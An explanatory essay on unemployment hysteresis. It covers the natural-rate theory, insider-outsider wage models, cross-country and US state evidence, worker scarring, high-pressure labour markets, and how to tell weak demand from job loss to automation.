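The standard view is that a country as a whole recovers fully from a slump. Milton Friedman argued in 1968 that weak spending can raise unemployment for a few years, but that unemployment then returns to its natural rate, which depends on things such as minimum wages, unions and how easily employers and jobseekers find each other. Ball (2009), in *Hysteresis in Unemployment*, puts the theory in one equation:

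π = π(−1) + α × (U − U*)

Here π is this year's inflation, π(−1) is last year's, U is the unemployment rate, U* is the natural rate, and α is a negative number. If α is −0.5 and unemployment stays four points above the natural rate, inflation falls by two points every year. Eventually the central bank cuts interest rates, spending picks up, and unemployment returns to U*, which the slump has not changed.

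### High unemployment in Europe

Western Europe in the 1980s did not fit this theory. *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem* (Blanchard and Summers, 1986) compared the region's unemployment rates with those in the United States.

| | United States | Britain | France | West Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–1970 | 4.7% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 1976–1980 | 6.7% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 3.7% |
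| 1985 | 7.3% | 12.0% | 10.7% | 8.4% |

Governments and central banks had cut spending and raised interest rates to bring inflation down, so a rise in unemployment was no surprise. But if the natural rate in Britain had still been 2.4 percent, as economists estimated for the late 1960s, unemployment in 1985 would have been nearly ten points above it and inflation should have been falling fast. Instead, inflation rose from 4.4 to 5.5 percent that year. Economists who used the equation to work out the natural rate from inflation therefore had to conclude that the natural rate had risen too, to 9.2 percent in Britain by 1981 to 1983, 6.9 percent in France and 6.2 percent in Germany.

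Blanchard and Summers looked for causes other than the slump that could have raised the natural rate of unemployment. British unemployment benefits replaced about half of a worker's earnings in both 1970 and 1983. An index of the mismatch between unemployed workers' occupations and job vacancies was almost the same in 1982 as in 1970. Productivity was growing more slowly, but this should raise unemployment only until workers get used to smaller pay rises. Countries that rearmed in the late 1930s had put people back to work quickly after years of low investment, which counted against some economists' view that firms had scrapped too many factories to employ everyone. Blanchard and Summers concluded that high unemployment had itself pushed up the natural rate.

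### Insiders and outsiders

Their explanation is that people with jobs set wages to suit themselves. The simplest version of the model comes from a second paper, *Hysteresis in Unemployment* (1986). Employment at firm i is

n(i) = (m − w) − a × (w(i) − w)

where m is the amount of money available for spending, w is the average wage and w(i) is the firm's own wage. All of these are logarithms, so a change of 0.03 is about 3 percent. Firms employ fewer people when wages in general are high relative to spending. A firm that pays more than its rivals also has to charge more, and loses customers at a rate that depends on a.

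The firm's existing workers, the *insiders*, set its wage before anyone knows what spending will be. A higher wage would cost some of them their jobs, and a lower one would make room for *outsiders*, whom they don't care about. They therefore choose the wage at which expected employment, E[n(i)], equals their own number, n*. All firms are alike, so they all end up paying the same wage and the last term of the hiring equation drops out. This leaves E[m] − w = n*, or w = E[m] − n*. Putting that wage back into the hiring equation gives

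n = n* + (m − E[m])

Employment equals the number of insiders plus any surprise in spending. If the insiders are simply the people who had jobs last year, then n* = n(−1) and

n = n(−1) + (m − E[m])

In this equation, employment has no tendency to return to its earlier level. If a firm has 100 workers on $40,000 each and spending is 3 percent lower than expected, it can afford a wage bill of $3.88 million instead of $4 million. Because the wage is already fixed, it employs 97 people. Next year those 97 are the insiders. They expect the firm to have $3.88 million again, exactly enough to keep all of them on $40,000. To bring back the other three, they would have to accept $38,800.

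Prices follow wages in this model, so if the workers at every firm took that cut, prices would also fall by 3 percent and everyone's pay would buy as much as before. But the insiders have no reason to take it, since their own jobs are safe. A favourable surprise has the opposite effect, because the firm hires outsiders, who become insiders and then set wages to protect their own jobs.

The model may also explain why unemployment sometimes stays at one level for years and then jumps. If laid-off workers still count as insiders for a few years, the group shrinks only after several bad years in a row. British unemployment rose sharply after 1920, stayed high until the Second World War, and was then low until the 1960s.

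### When the unemployed have some influence

Insiders don't usually have this much power. When unemployment is high, they have more to fear from losing their jobs, and their employer can more easily threaten to replace them with cheaper workers. Blanchard and Summers therefore let insiders accept a lower wage when many people are out of work, so that expected employment exceeds their own number:

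E[n] = n(−1) + b × (n̄ − E[n])

Here n̄ is the labour force, so the bracket is expected unemployment, and b measures how much influence the unemployed have. The model ignores people who are briefly between jobs. Collecting the E[n] terms gives (1 + b) × E[n] = n(−1) + b × n̄. Subtracting (1 + b) × n̄ from both sides, dividing by 1 + b and adding the surprise in spending gives

n − n̄ = (n(−1) − n̄) ÷ (1 + b) + (m − E[m])

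A share 1 ÷ (1 + b) of any shortfall in employment therefore remains from one year to the next. The table shows how much of a 3 percent fall would remain.

| Influence of the unemployed (b) | Share surviving each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.0% | 3.0% | none |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.9% | 1.2% | 7.3 years |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 3.1 years |
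| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1 year |

The loss is permanent only if the unemployed have no influence, but if they have a little, it can still last a decade or more. In about a century of data, Blanchard and Summers found that 93 percent of a rise in unemployment survived from one year to the next in Britain, and 90 percent in the United States. The margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the British figure is consistent with anything from a half-life of four years to no recovery at all. It also doesn't show that insiders were responsible, because unemployment would persist just as much if spending stayed weak for years.

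### When the long-term unemployed stop counting

Insiders are not essential to the argument. People who have been out of work for a long time may stop competing for jobs, because they have lost skills or given up, or because employers ignore them. They then do nothing to hold down wages. Blanchard and Summers capture this by letting only people who have just lost their jobs influence the wage:

E[n] = n(−1) + b × (n(−1) − E[n])

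Expected employment equals the previous period's employment, E[n] = n(−1), whatever the value of b. The three people who lost their jobs would restrain wages if they were still looking hard for work, but by the next round of bargaining they no longer influence the outcome, and employment stays at 97.

Blanchard and Summers think this version is too strong, since the number of people recently out of work also depends on how high unemployment is. But British research by Layard and Nickell suggested that nearly all the restraint on wages came from people who had been unemployed for a year or less.

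Economists still disagree about which mechanism matters more. Ball sees little evidence for the insider explanation. The natural rate rose most after disinflation in countries that paid unemployment benefits indefinitely, which fits better with the idea that unemployed people gradually stop looking for work. But Roa Rozo (2023) found support for the insider explanation in a study of 73 economies. If insiders are the main cause, higher spending could bring outsiders back into jobs fairly quickly, but job openings alone may not bring back people who have stopped looking.

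### Evidence from many countries

If weak spending raises the natural rate of unemployment, inflation should fall as the rate rises, because actual unemployment is above it. If something else raises the rate, such as stricter firing rules, inflation should hold steady or rise, because unemployment is at or below its new natural level. Ball used this difference to test for hysteresis in 20 developed countries between 1980 and 2007, looking at every case in which the estimated natural rate moved by at least three percentage points within ten years. The eight large rises tended to come with big drops in inflation and the nine large falls with big increases, as hysteresis would predict.

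Later falls in the estimated natural rate of unemployment show that the damage was often not permanent. Spain's rate rose from 6.5 percent in 1980 to 14.4 percent in 1995, then fell to 7.5 percent by 2007. The rise still lasted fifteen years, which is a large part of a working life.

Not every slump raised the natural rate. Ball (1999) attributed much of the difference to how central banks responded. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates sharply when recessions began in the early 1980s, but many European central banks waited until they were sure inflation was beaten, and unemployment there stayed high. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a central bank that believed the natural rate had risen would have had good reason to keep interest rates high.

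Ball and Onken (2021), in *Hysteresis in unemployment*, measured the effect using the natural rates that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had estimated at the time for 29 countries. When unemployment was one percentage point above the natural rate for a year, both rates ended up 0.16 points higher in the long run. A slump that kept unemployment three points too high for two years would therefore add about one point to both rates (0.16 × 3 × 2). Falls in unemployment had larger lasting effects than rises.

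*Is Unemployment on Steroids in Advanced Economies?*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Di Bella, Grigoli and Ramirez (2018), uses no estimates of the natural rate. Instead, it examines how wages, output and unemployment had moved together in 23 countries since the 1990s. To identify changes in demand, it assumes that only productivity affects real wages in the long run and that changes in the supply of labour have no lasting effect on output. In the median country, a typical rise in demand lowered unemployment by about 0.6 percentage points after two years, and the effect did not fade.

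The method allows demand to have permanent effects but can't establish that it does. Di Bella and colleagues chose it because, in most of the countries, statistical tests could not rule out that unemployment drifts without ever returning to an average. With only 15 to 28 years of data per country, such tests can hardly distinguish a very slow return from none, and two kinds of test identified different countries as exceptions. When they assumed instead that the effects of demand must eventually disappear, the median effect still took four years to disappear. Their evidence for effects that last several years is therefore much stronger than their evidence for permanent ones.

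### Whether the estimates just follow unemployment

Much of this evidence depends on estimates of the natural rate, which economists derive partly from actual unemployment. Ball starts with a smoothed version of the unemployment rate and lowers it when inflation is falling. If the correction is too small, any long slump will seem to have raised the natural rate. A central bank that forces inflation down also causes a long slump, so rises in the estimated rate would then coincide with falls in inflation even without hysteresis.

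The correction could well be too small, because it assumes that inflation keeps falling for as long as unemployment is too high. Suppose people have come to expect 2 percent inflation whatever happened last year, so that

π = 2 + α × (U − U*)

With α at −0.5 and unemployment two points above the natural rate, inflation would stay at 1 percent year after year. An economist using Friedman's version would see stable inflation and wrongly conclude that unemployment was at its natural rate, overestimating that rate by two points. The Angry Bear blog post *NAWRU III Hysteresis* makes a similar point about the euro area, where official estimates of the natural rate have closely tracked unemployment this century, as they must when inflation is stable.

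This is a bigger problem for Ball and Onken than for studies of the early 1980s, when few people expected inflation to stay near a target. It also can't explain Europe's high unemployment, which didn't depend on estimates. But it weakens the case that unemployment stayed high because the slump changed the labour market, rather than because spending stayed too low for a very long time.

### Full and incomplete recoveries in American states

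American states provide many more slumps to study than the country as a whole. In *Hysteresis and the Role of Downward Nominal Wage Rigidity*, Ahn and Eo (2025) used the number of jobs on employers' payrolls in each state from 1960 to 2023. Their statistical model estimates the probability that a state was in an expansion, a U-shaped recession or an L-shaped recession in each quarter. After a U-shaped recession, jobs grow faster than usual for five quarters, just enough to make up the loss. After an L-shaped recession, growth returns to normal without making up the loss, so the number of jobs stays below its old path.

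U-shaped recessions became rarer after the 1990s, although the model classes the brief collapse of 2020 as U-shaped for most states. Nationally, it classes the recession of 2007 to 2009 as L-shaped using jobs data but U-shaped using output data. States often differed from one another. Wisconsin, which has a lot of manufacturing, had L-shaped recessions in the 1980s, while New York had no recession until the early 1990s.

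Weak demand seems to matter, as Blanchard and Summers would expect, but the size of a slump may matter more than its cause. Ahn and Eo treated a quarter of rising unemployment and falling inflation as a sign of weak demand, and a quarter in which both rose as a sign of supply problems. Weak demand raised the probability of an L-shaped recession by 8.8 percentage points, and supply problems raised it by 4.2. Once Ahn and Eo controlled for how much unemployment had risen, these effects shrank to 2.4 and 2.0 points.

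Ahn and Eo also found that recoveries were less complete where employers did not cut pay. If prices are rising slowly and wages can't fall, labour stays expensive and firms cut jobs instead. They measured this with the share of workers whose hourly pay had not changed over the year. In states where that share rose by more than average during a recession, the probability of an L-shaped rather than a U-shaped recession was about 6 percentage points higher. Unexpected interest-rate cuts also did more to prevent L-shaped recessions in these states. Deeper slumps may explain part of the 6-point difference, because employers in serious trouble are more likely to freeze pay and the comparison does not adjust for how much unemployment rose.

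An L-shaped recession is also weaker evidence of lasting harm than the name suggests. A state that takes eight years to recover would probably be classed as L-shaped, because the model allows only five quarters for the rebound. A state can also have permanently fewer jobs because people have moved away, as Blanchard and Katz found, without any fall in the share of people who work. Ahn and Eo found that the employment rate was about 1.6 points lower after L-shaped recessions, but they followed it for only a year.

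### The slow American recovery after 2009

The case against hysteresis is strongest for the United States. *The Disappointing Recovery of Output after 2009* (Fernald, Hall and colleagues, 2017) examined why output per person had grown so slowly even though unemployment had fallen at its usual pace. They estimated how fast output normally grows as unemployment falls, and compared the seven years after mid-2009 with the three previous recoveries. Growth was 1.8 percentage points a year slower, which added up to a shortfall of 13.5 percent. Slower productivity growth accounted for about 7 points of this and lower labour force participation for about 6.

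They argue that the recession caused neither the slowdown in productivity growth nor the fall in participation. Productivity growth had slowed by early 2006, before the recession began. Forecasters had predicted in 2006 that participation would fall as the baby boomers retired and the long rise in women's employment levelled off. Participation fell by 1.8 percentage points between 2010 and 2016, and changes in age, education, sex and marital status explain 1.2 points of that fall.

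Fernald and colleagues attribute the other 0.6 points mainly to older trends that they expected to continue, partly because the deep recessions of the early 1980s had no comparable effect. The late recovery in participation among people aged 25 to 54 suggests they were partly wrong, but it is equally evidence against the view that the damage was permanent.

American unemployment has also fallen after every postwar recession. In *Why Has the US Economy Recovered So Consistently from Every Recession?*, Hall and Kudlyak (2020) found that unemployment fell by about a tenth of its current level each year in every recovery. At that pace, unemployment of 10 percent would fall to 5.3 percent in six years, close to what happened between 2009 and 2015.

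If the natural rate started at 5 percent, Ball and Onken's average effect implies that it would have risen to about 7 percent by the end of 2013. But unemployment fell to 3.5 percent in 2019, with inflation still around 2 percent.

Hysteresis could still be real in Europe. Blanchard and Summers thought it was much weaker in the United States, where few workers bargain through unions. The regular fall in unemployment also does not show whether some people had stopped looking for work.

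### A queue of 110 people for 100 jobs

A country's unemployment rate can recover fully after a slump even if some individuals suffer lasting harm. Suppose 110 people want to work and employers have 100 jobs. Employers hire from the front of a queue, and being laid off or out of work for a long time moves a person towards the back. If that person misses out on a job as a result, someone else gets it, and 10 people are unemployed either way.

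Suppose 20 of the 110 have been scarred in this way and 12 of them have jobs, compared with 88 of the other 90, so the employment rates are 60 and 98 percent. A researcher who multiplied the 38-point gap by the 20 scarred workers would conclude that scarring had reduced employment by between seven and eight jobs. In fact it has not reduced total employment, because employers still have 100 people at work. Von Wachter's estimate of how much displaced workers lower national employment uses the same multiplication.

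A French experiment shows that people displace one another in this way. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, studied a programme in which private agencies helped young graduates struggling to find work. They randomly assigned 235 local areas to have none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of their eligible jobseekers in the programme, then randomly chose who would get help within each area. This let them compare people left out in areas with the programme to people in areas without it. If the programme created extra jobs, the two groups should have done equally well.

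After eight months, people who had been offered help were more likely to have a stable job than those left out in the same area. But part of this gain seems to have come at the expense of those left out, who did worse than similar people in areas without the programme. This effect was strongest where the labour market was weak. The gains were temporary, and the programme did little for total employment. An ordinary trial, which compares only people in the same area, would have made the programme look much more successful.

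The experiment moved people up the queue, but the same arithmetic applies to scarring, which moves them down. However, eight months may be too short for employers to create jobs in response. The number of jobs isn't fixed over longer periods, and countries whose labour forces grow usually end up with more people in work.

### When personal scars lower the total

Scarring can reduce total employment when employers run out of other people to hire. Suppose 5 of the 110 have become unemployable.

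| Jobs employers want to fill | Employed if all 110 are employable | Employed if 5 are not | Jobs lost to scarring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 105 | 105 | 105 | 0 |
| 108 | 108 | 105 | 3 |

The scars don't affect total unemployment during the slump, when employers want 100 people, but they start to matter once demand has recovered. Once employers have hired 105 people, they can expand only by hiring from one another, so they bid up wages. If this pushes up inflation, the central bank will probably slow spending. Unemployment then stops falling at 5 in 110, or 4.5 percent, instead of 2 in 110, or 1.8 percent, which means the natural rate has risen.

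Lasting damage to workers can also lower total employment, even while other people are still unemployed, if those who have been out of work longest stop competing for jobs. Wages then fall less in a slump, so employers have less reason to hire. Blanchard and Summers describe this mechanism for the long-term unemployed, and its strength depends on how many of them stop competing.

Both mechanisms depend on the damage lasting when employers need more workers. People who have lost skills may stay unemployable, but an employer with vacancies and no other candidates may be willing to interview people who only have a gap in their work history.

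## Whether a strong labour market undoes the damage

Employers with vacancies and few applicants may hire people they would once have turned down. There is much better evidence that a strong labour market draws people back into work than that it repairs the earlier harm or that the gains last. People who recommend a strong labour market as a remedy for scarring often merge these three claims. Suppose a welder lost her job in 2009, stopped looking in 2011 and found work in 2018, when employers were short of staff. The strong market drew her back into work, but it repaired the earlier harm only if she now earns what she would have earned without the layoff, and the gain lasts only if she stays in work after hiring slows to its normal pace.

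### Moving up when workers are scarce

Okun (1973), in *Upward Mobility in a High-pressure Economy*, argued that very low unemployment gives people better jobs as well as more jobs. His evidence came from 1970, when unemployment was 4.9 percent and there were about 1.2 million fewer jobs than there would have been at 4 percent. Most of the missing jobs would have been in industries that mainly employed adult men, above all the makers of durable goods such as cars and machinery. If each industry had hired in its usual proportions, men aged 25 and over would have taken 61 percent of the 1.2 million jobs, but past experience suggested they would have taken only 27 percent.

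Okun's explanation was that people climb a job ladder. Some men leave poor jobs for better ones, and women and teenagers take the jobs those men leave. Women and teenagers also get some of the factory jobs that would normally go to men.

This happens because employers who spend a lot on training pay more than the going rate to keep their staff. They usually have a queue of applicants as a result, so when they need more staff they can lower their hiring standards instead of raising pay. They accept younger and less experienced people, and interview applicants they would previously have excluded for being women or lacking a diploma. Low-wage employers lose workers to them and have to raise pay quickly.

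Okun expected some of the benefit to last, because firms are reluctant to lay off people they have trained, and experience in a good job helps people get another. But his figures covered whole industries and did not follow individual workers from bad jobs to good ones. When other economists doubted that the move to better jobs was permanent, Okun replied that it only had to last long enough to matter. He also called for training programmes during booms, when employers are most willing to hire.

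Moving to better employers would probably repair more of the damage for people like the Canadian graduates, who caught up that way, than for the laid-off workers in Washington State. It would do less for the Washington workers because little of their wage loss came from moving to lower-paying firms.

### Who gains while it lasts

The idea came back in the autumn of 2016, when Janet Yellen, then head of the Federal Reserve, raised the possibility of running a "high-pressure economy" for a time. Aaronson, Daly and colleagues (2019), in *Okun Revisited*, tested who would benefit. They used household survey data on Americans aged 25 to 64 from 1976 to 2018 and fitted a simple equation for each disadvantaged group:

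gap(t) = α + β × (U(t) − U*(t)) + ε(t)

The gap is the group's unemployment rate minus that of white people, or of college graduates, of the same sex. U is the national unemployment rate and U* is the natural rate. α is the gap when unemployment is at its natural rate, and β is how much the gap widens for each extra percentage point of national unemployment.

| Group | Compared with | Gap at the natural rate (α) | Change per point (β) |
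|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | White men | 4.4 points | 0.91 |
| Black women | White women | 4.2 | 0.51 |
| Hispanic men | White men | 2.2 | 0.39 |
| Hispanic women | White women | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| Men with no more than high school | Male graduates | 3.4 | 0.97 |
| Women with no more than high school | Female graduates | 3.3 | 0.56 |

A strong labour market helps these groups more than others, but it can't close the gaps. The gap between Black and white men's unemployment rates narrows by 0.91 points for each point that national unemployment falls, so national unemployment would have to be almost five points below the natural rate before the two groups were equal. With a natural rate of about 4.5 percent, that would mean unemployment below zero.

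Aaronson and colleagues also tested whether the last stretch of a boom does extra good, as it might if employers lower their standards only when they are desperate for workers. Across four business cycles, the effect of a strong labour market on racial and ethnic gaps was larger when unemployment was below its natural rate in 11 of 16 cases, but only five of those differences were statistically significant. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Justin Wolfers ran a similar test on education gaps in 32 countries and found a stronger effect in tight markets in 16 of them and a weaker one in the rest.

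Gaps in hourly pay between groups did not narrow in strong labour markets. This may be partly because the people who join a group's workforce in a boom tend to be low earners, which pulls down the group's average pay even if everyone already in work gets a raise.

### How quickly the gains fade

Fallick and Krolikowski (2018), in *Hysteresis in Employment among Disadvantaged Workers*, looked for lasting effects in about forty years of data from the 50 states. They studied men aged 25 to 54 with no more than a high-school education, using this equation:

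E(s,t) = α(s) + γ(t) + β × E(s,t−1) + δ₀ × U(s,t) + δ₁ × U(s,t−1) + trend terms + ε(s,t)

E is these men's employment rate in state s and year t, after removing its long-run trend, and U is the state's unemployment rate. α(s) is a constant for each state, γ(t) is a constant for each year, and the trend terms allow for each state's normal unemployment. If only current conditions mattered, β would be zero. A positive β means that, at a given unemployment rate, employment is higher this year because more of these men had jobs last year.

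They estimated β at 0.55. A one-point fall in unemployment raises these men's employment rate by about 2 points at first. If unemployment then returned to normal, 1.1 points of the gain would remain after one year, 0.6 after two and 0.3 after three. The effects of bad years faded at about the same rate as those of good years.

The effects can still add up when slack lasts for years. Fallick and Krolikowski calculated that the boom of the late 1990s raised these men's employment rate by up to 1 percentage point beyond its immediate effect. After the 2008 recession, the lingering effect of earlier bad years lowered the rate by as much as 4 points in 2011, and by three-quarters of a point in 2016, when unemployment was almost back to its natural rate.

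They also simulated the policy that interested Yellen. In one version, unemployment rose gradually from its very low level in 2000 to the natural rate in 2005. In the other, a recession came first. By 2006 the men's employment rate was practically the same in both, so the boom left no lasting gain.

This is good evidence against large lasting gains, but weaker evidence against small permanent ones. The calculation compounds a one-year estimate, and Hershbein and Stuart showed that a related method can make permanent losses seem to fade. Removing the long-run trend could also hide a permanent change, because if a man went on disability benefits in a slump and never returned to work, his absence may be counted as part of the trend. Fallick and Krolikowski acknowledge that some of these long-run movements may have started in recessions.

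Aaronson and colleagues found more sign of persistence in labour force participation than in unemployment. In their tests on people aged 25 to 54, unemployment rates generally tended to return to an earlier level or path, but participation rates did not clearly do so. The tests do not separate good years from bad, so this could mean that people who start work in a boom stay in the labour force, but it could equally mean that slumps drive people out for good.

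A boom can also do some lasting harm. College enrolment tends to fall when jobs are plentiful, and some young people may leave education for work that disappears in the next recession.

### Why good years don't make up for bad ones

Hotchkiss and Moore (2018), in *Some Like It Hot*, followed individuals instead of states. They used two long-running surveys of Americans, one covering people born between 1957 and 1964 and the other people born between 1980 and 1984. They compared the share of time each person spent unemployed with the gap between the state's unemployment rate and its long-run level in the same year, two years earlier and four years earlier. They also allowed for differences between people that don't change over time.

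In a 2020 revision, they found that a strong labour market still helped people two years later, and helped Black workers more than white workers. Point for point, good years helped Black workers slightly more than bad years hurt them. But a rough calculation from their averages shows that bad years were worse and more common.

| | Strong years | Weak years |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment compared with its long-run rate | 0.78 points below | 1.2 points above |
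| Effect of each point on Black workers' share of time unemployed, two years later | 1.1 points | 0.93 points |
| Effect of an average year | −0.86 points | +1.12 points |
| Number of years in 100 | 27 | 73 |
| Total effect | −23 | +81 |

The harm is more than three times the benefit. In another comment on the paper by Aaronson and colleagues, Hotchkiss calculated that the strong market of the late 2010s would have had to last through 2022 and then another 12 years to offset the preceding slump's effect on Black men's unemployment relative to white men's.

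These totals reflect the pattern of American business cycles as much as the effects of strong labour markets. If weak years had been as mild and as rare as strong ones, the benefit would have slightly exceeded the harm. Hotchkiss and Moore therefore conclude that preventing deep recessions would do more for disadvantaged workers than prolonging booms.

They also compared the effect of a slump's depth with that of its length. An extra point of unemployment raised the share of time people spent unemployed that year by 0.42 points, while an extra year of a weak market raised it by 0.07. The 0.07 measures only whether, for example, the fifth year of a slump is worse than the second at the same unemployment rate. Each extra year also does the harm that its own unemployment rate implies, so a long slump can do far more damage than a short one even if no single year in it is unusually harmful.

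### Two recoveries

The recoveries after 2008 and 2020 provide a rough test, because the first slump was long and the second was short but extremely deep. The table gives rounded figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| | Employment rate, ages 25 to 54 |
|---|---|
| 2007 | 80% |
| 2010 | 75% |
| 2015 | 77% |
| 2019 | 80% |
| April 2020 | 70% |
| 2022 | 80% |
| 2023 | 81% |

Between 2015 and 2019 the employment rate rose by about three points, and roughly half of the rise came from higher participation. Many of the missing workers were therefore not out of work permanently, whatever the cause, although Yagan's results for 2015 and the trends that Fernald and colleagues expected to continue had both suggested that they might be.

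It is harder to say whether the strong market brought them back or they would have returned anyway. At the rate Fallick and Krolikowski estimated, the remaining shortfall among less-educated men would have shrunk from three-quarters of a percentage point in 2016 to about a tenth of a point by 2019, even with unemployment only at its natural rate. Unemployment fell well below that rate, so time and strong demand were acting together. Economists also disagree about how much of the weak employment after 2008 was caused by the recession.

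The labour market collapsed much faster in the pandemic. Stevenson (2020), in *The Initial Impact of COVID-19 on Labor Market Outcomes Across Groups*, reports that measured unemployment reached 14.7 percent in April 2020. The true rate may have exceeded 20 percent, because the survey had trouble classifying people whose workplaces had suddenly closed. More than a quarter of those with jobs in February were unemployed, outside the labour force or absent from work at some point in the next three months. Most of the early job losses were temporary, but 2.9 million people had lost their jobs permanently by June, and Stevenson expected that number to keep growing.

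Hotchkiss and Moore expected lasting harm too. They predicted that by 2025 the pandemic recession would have undone part of the progress Black workers made relative to white workers between 2017 and 2019. They based this forecast on official July 2020 projections of a slow recovery. But unemployment was down to 3.5 percent by July 2022, so the forecast failed mainly because the slump ended sooner than projected.

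Adding up how far unemployment was above 5 percent in each year is one way to measure both the depth and the length of a slump. Using annual averages, the total is about 21 percentage points for 2008 to 2015 and between 3 and 4 for 2020 and 2021. By this measure, there was about six times as much slack in the earlier period, even though unemployment peaked higher in 2020. A very high rate for a few months seems to do much less lasting damage than a moderately high rate for several years.

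The comparison can't isolate the effect of the slump's length, however. Many people who lost work in 2020 went back to their old employers, so they kept the seniority and well-matched jobs that displaced workers usually lose. The government also supported incomes on a huge scale, and spending recovered quickly. An equally short slump with permanent layoffs might have done more lasting damage.

### Who is in the recovered figure

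The 80 percent figures for 2007 and 2019 describe partly different people. By 2019, everyone aged 43 or over in 2007 had left the 25-to-54 group, and those aged 13 to 24 in 2007 had joined it. This replaced twelve of the group's thirty single-year age cohorts. Immigration and emigration changed the group further.

Suppose the group has 100 people, of whom 80 work before a slump. Twelve years later, 40 of the 100 are newcomers.

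| | People | Employed | Employment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slump | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Twelve years later: original members | 60 | 46 | 77% |
| Twelve years later: newcomers | 40 | 34 | 85% |
| Twelve years later: everyone | 100 | 80 | 80% |

Assuming the original members' employment rate would otherwise have stayed at 80 percent, two fewer of them have jobs than would have, even though the overall rate has fully recovered. Similarly, newcomers filled most of the new jobs in places exposed to Chinese imports.

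The figure also leaves out a factory worker who lost his job at 50 and retired at 56 because nobody would hire him. It doesn't measure pay either. The men laid off in the early 1980s had still not made up their lost earnings after the booms of the late 1980s and late 1990s, but those with jobs counted as employed.

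## Telling weak demand from job loss to machines

A strong labour market can bring people back to work only if employers hire more of them when spending rises. That happened after 2008, but it may not happen for people whose work a machine does more cheaply. Weak demand and automation can produce the same unemployment rate, so economists also look at vacancies, wages, inflation and how unemployment is spread across occupations.

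### Two economies with 8 percent unemployment

In two hypothetical economies, unemployment has risen from 4 to 8 percent. In the slump economy, households and firms have cut their spending, and unemployment has doubled in every trade. In the automation economy, spending has kept growing, but machines have taken over most bookkeeping, which used to employ a tenth of the labour force. Unemployment is 44 percent among bookkeepers and still 4 percent among everyone else (0.1 × 44 + 0.9 × 4 = 8).

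| | Slump economy | Automation economy |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | Few in any trade | Plenty outside bookkeeping |
| Wages | Slow growth everywhere | Falling for bookkeepers, rising where employers are short of staff |
| Inflation | Falling | Steady |
| Unemployment by occupation | Higher everywhere | Higher in one trade |
| Effect of extra spending | Mostly more jobs | Mostly higher pay and prices, until bookkeepers can do other work |

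Real economies are harder to read, especially their vacancy figures. Vacancies are normally scarce when unemployment is high, a relationship economists plot as the Beveridge curve. If both are high, employers seem unable to use the people available. But Rothstein (2015), in *The Great Recession and its Aftermath*, points out that the number of vacancies depends on how much employers offer and how choosy they are. A firm with plenty of applicants may advertise at $16 an hour instead of $20, or wait for someone with five years' experience. The vacancy then stays open for months and adds to the count, although the firm doesn't want more workers than before.

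The other signs can mislead too. Average pay can rise in a slump because low-paid workers lose their jobs first. Inflation responds to oil prices as well as to spending. Unemployment also rises unevenly in an ordinary recession, usually most among builders and factory workers.

A bigger problem is that these signs mainly detect a mismatch between workers and jobs. If machines became cheaper than people in nearly every trade, vacancies would be scarce and pay growth weak everywhere, as in a slump. The main difference would be that output kept growing. In the speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) calls this possibility a "jobless boom".

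### The automation scare of the early 1960s

American unemployment reached 7.1 percent in May 1961 and still averaged 5.7 percent in 1963, two years into a recovery. That year the economist Charles Killingsworth told Congress that automation had shifted demand from workers with little schooling to well-educated ones. If he was right, extra spending would soon run into shortages of educated workers and leave the others unemployed. *The Triple Revolution*, a 1964 memorandum to President Johnson from a group of academics and activists, went further and argued that computer-controlled machines would need less and less human labour.

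The president's Council of Economic Advisers blamed weak spending instead. It thought a large tax cut could bring unemployment down to 4 percent without much inflation, and Congress passed one in February 1964.

| | Unemployment | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| 1963 | 5.7% | 1.3% |
| 1965 | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| 1966 | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| 1969 | 3.5% | 5.5% |

Unemployment had fallen to 4 percent by the end of 1965, and the shortages that Killingsworth expected had not stopped the expansion. Less-educated workers also benefited from the expansion. Unemployment among Black and other non-white workers, who had less schooling on average, fell from 12.4 percent in 1961 to 6.4 percent in 1969. In 1966 a national commission on automation concluded that slow growth in demand had been the main cause of high unemployment.

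The Vietnam War confounded the test, because from 1965 it raised government spending and took young men out of the civilian labour force. Inflation above 5 percent in 1969 also suggests that no slack was left by then. Killingsworth pointed out that unemployment figures leave out men with little schooling who had stopped looking for work. The council was right about the total number of jobs, but the people who had lost jobs to machines were not necessarily back at work.

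### The dispute after 2008

The argument returned when unemployment stayed above 8 percent for 43 months. In 2010 Narayana Kocherlakota, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, said firms had jobs but couldn't find suitable workers. He thought location, skills and demography were probably all to blame. If he was right, pay should have been rising where employers were short of staff, and unemployment should have stopped falling while it was still well above its old level.

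Lazear and Spletzer (2012), in *The United States Labor Market*, took "structural" to mean permanent, or at least long-lasting, and doubted that such a change could have happened so fast. Unemployment had risen from 4.4 to 10.0 percent in about two and a half years, while manufacturing's share of employment had been declining for half a century. They also noted that economists had talked of a higher natural rate in the early 1980s, when unemployment peaked at 10.8 percent. Unemployment was below 4 percent by 2000.

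To test for structural change, they split the rise in unemployment into two parts:

change in unemployment = Σ (change in group's share × its average unemployment rate) + Σ (change in group's unemployment rate × its average share)

The groups can be industries, age groups or levels of education. The first sum measures how much the labour force has shifted towards groups with high unemployment, and it was close to zero or negative. Almost all of the rise came from higher unemployment within groups, which Lazear and Spletzer treat as mainly cyclical.

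But this formula would not identify the automation economy. Government statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so bookkeepers would still make up a tenth of the labour force. The whole four-point rise would fall into the second sum and look cyclical. Lazear and Spletzer acknowledge that some changes within groups can be structural.

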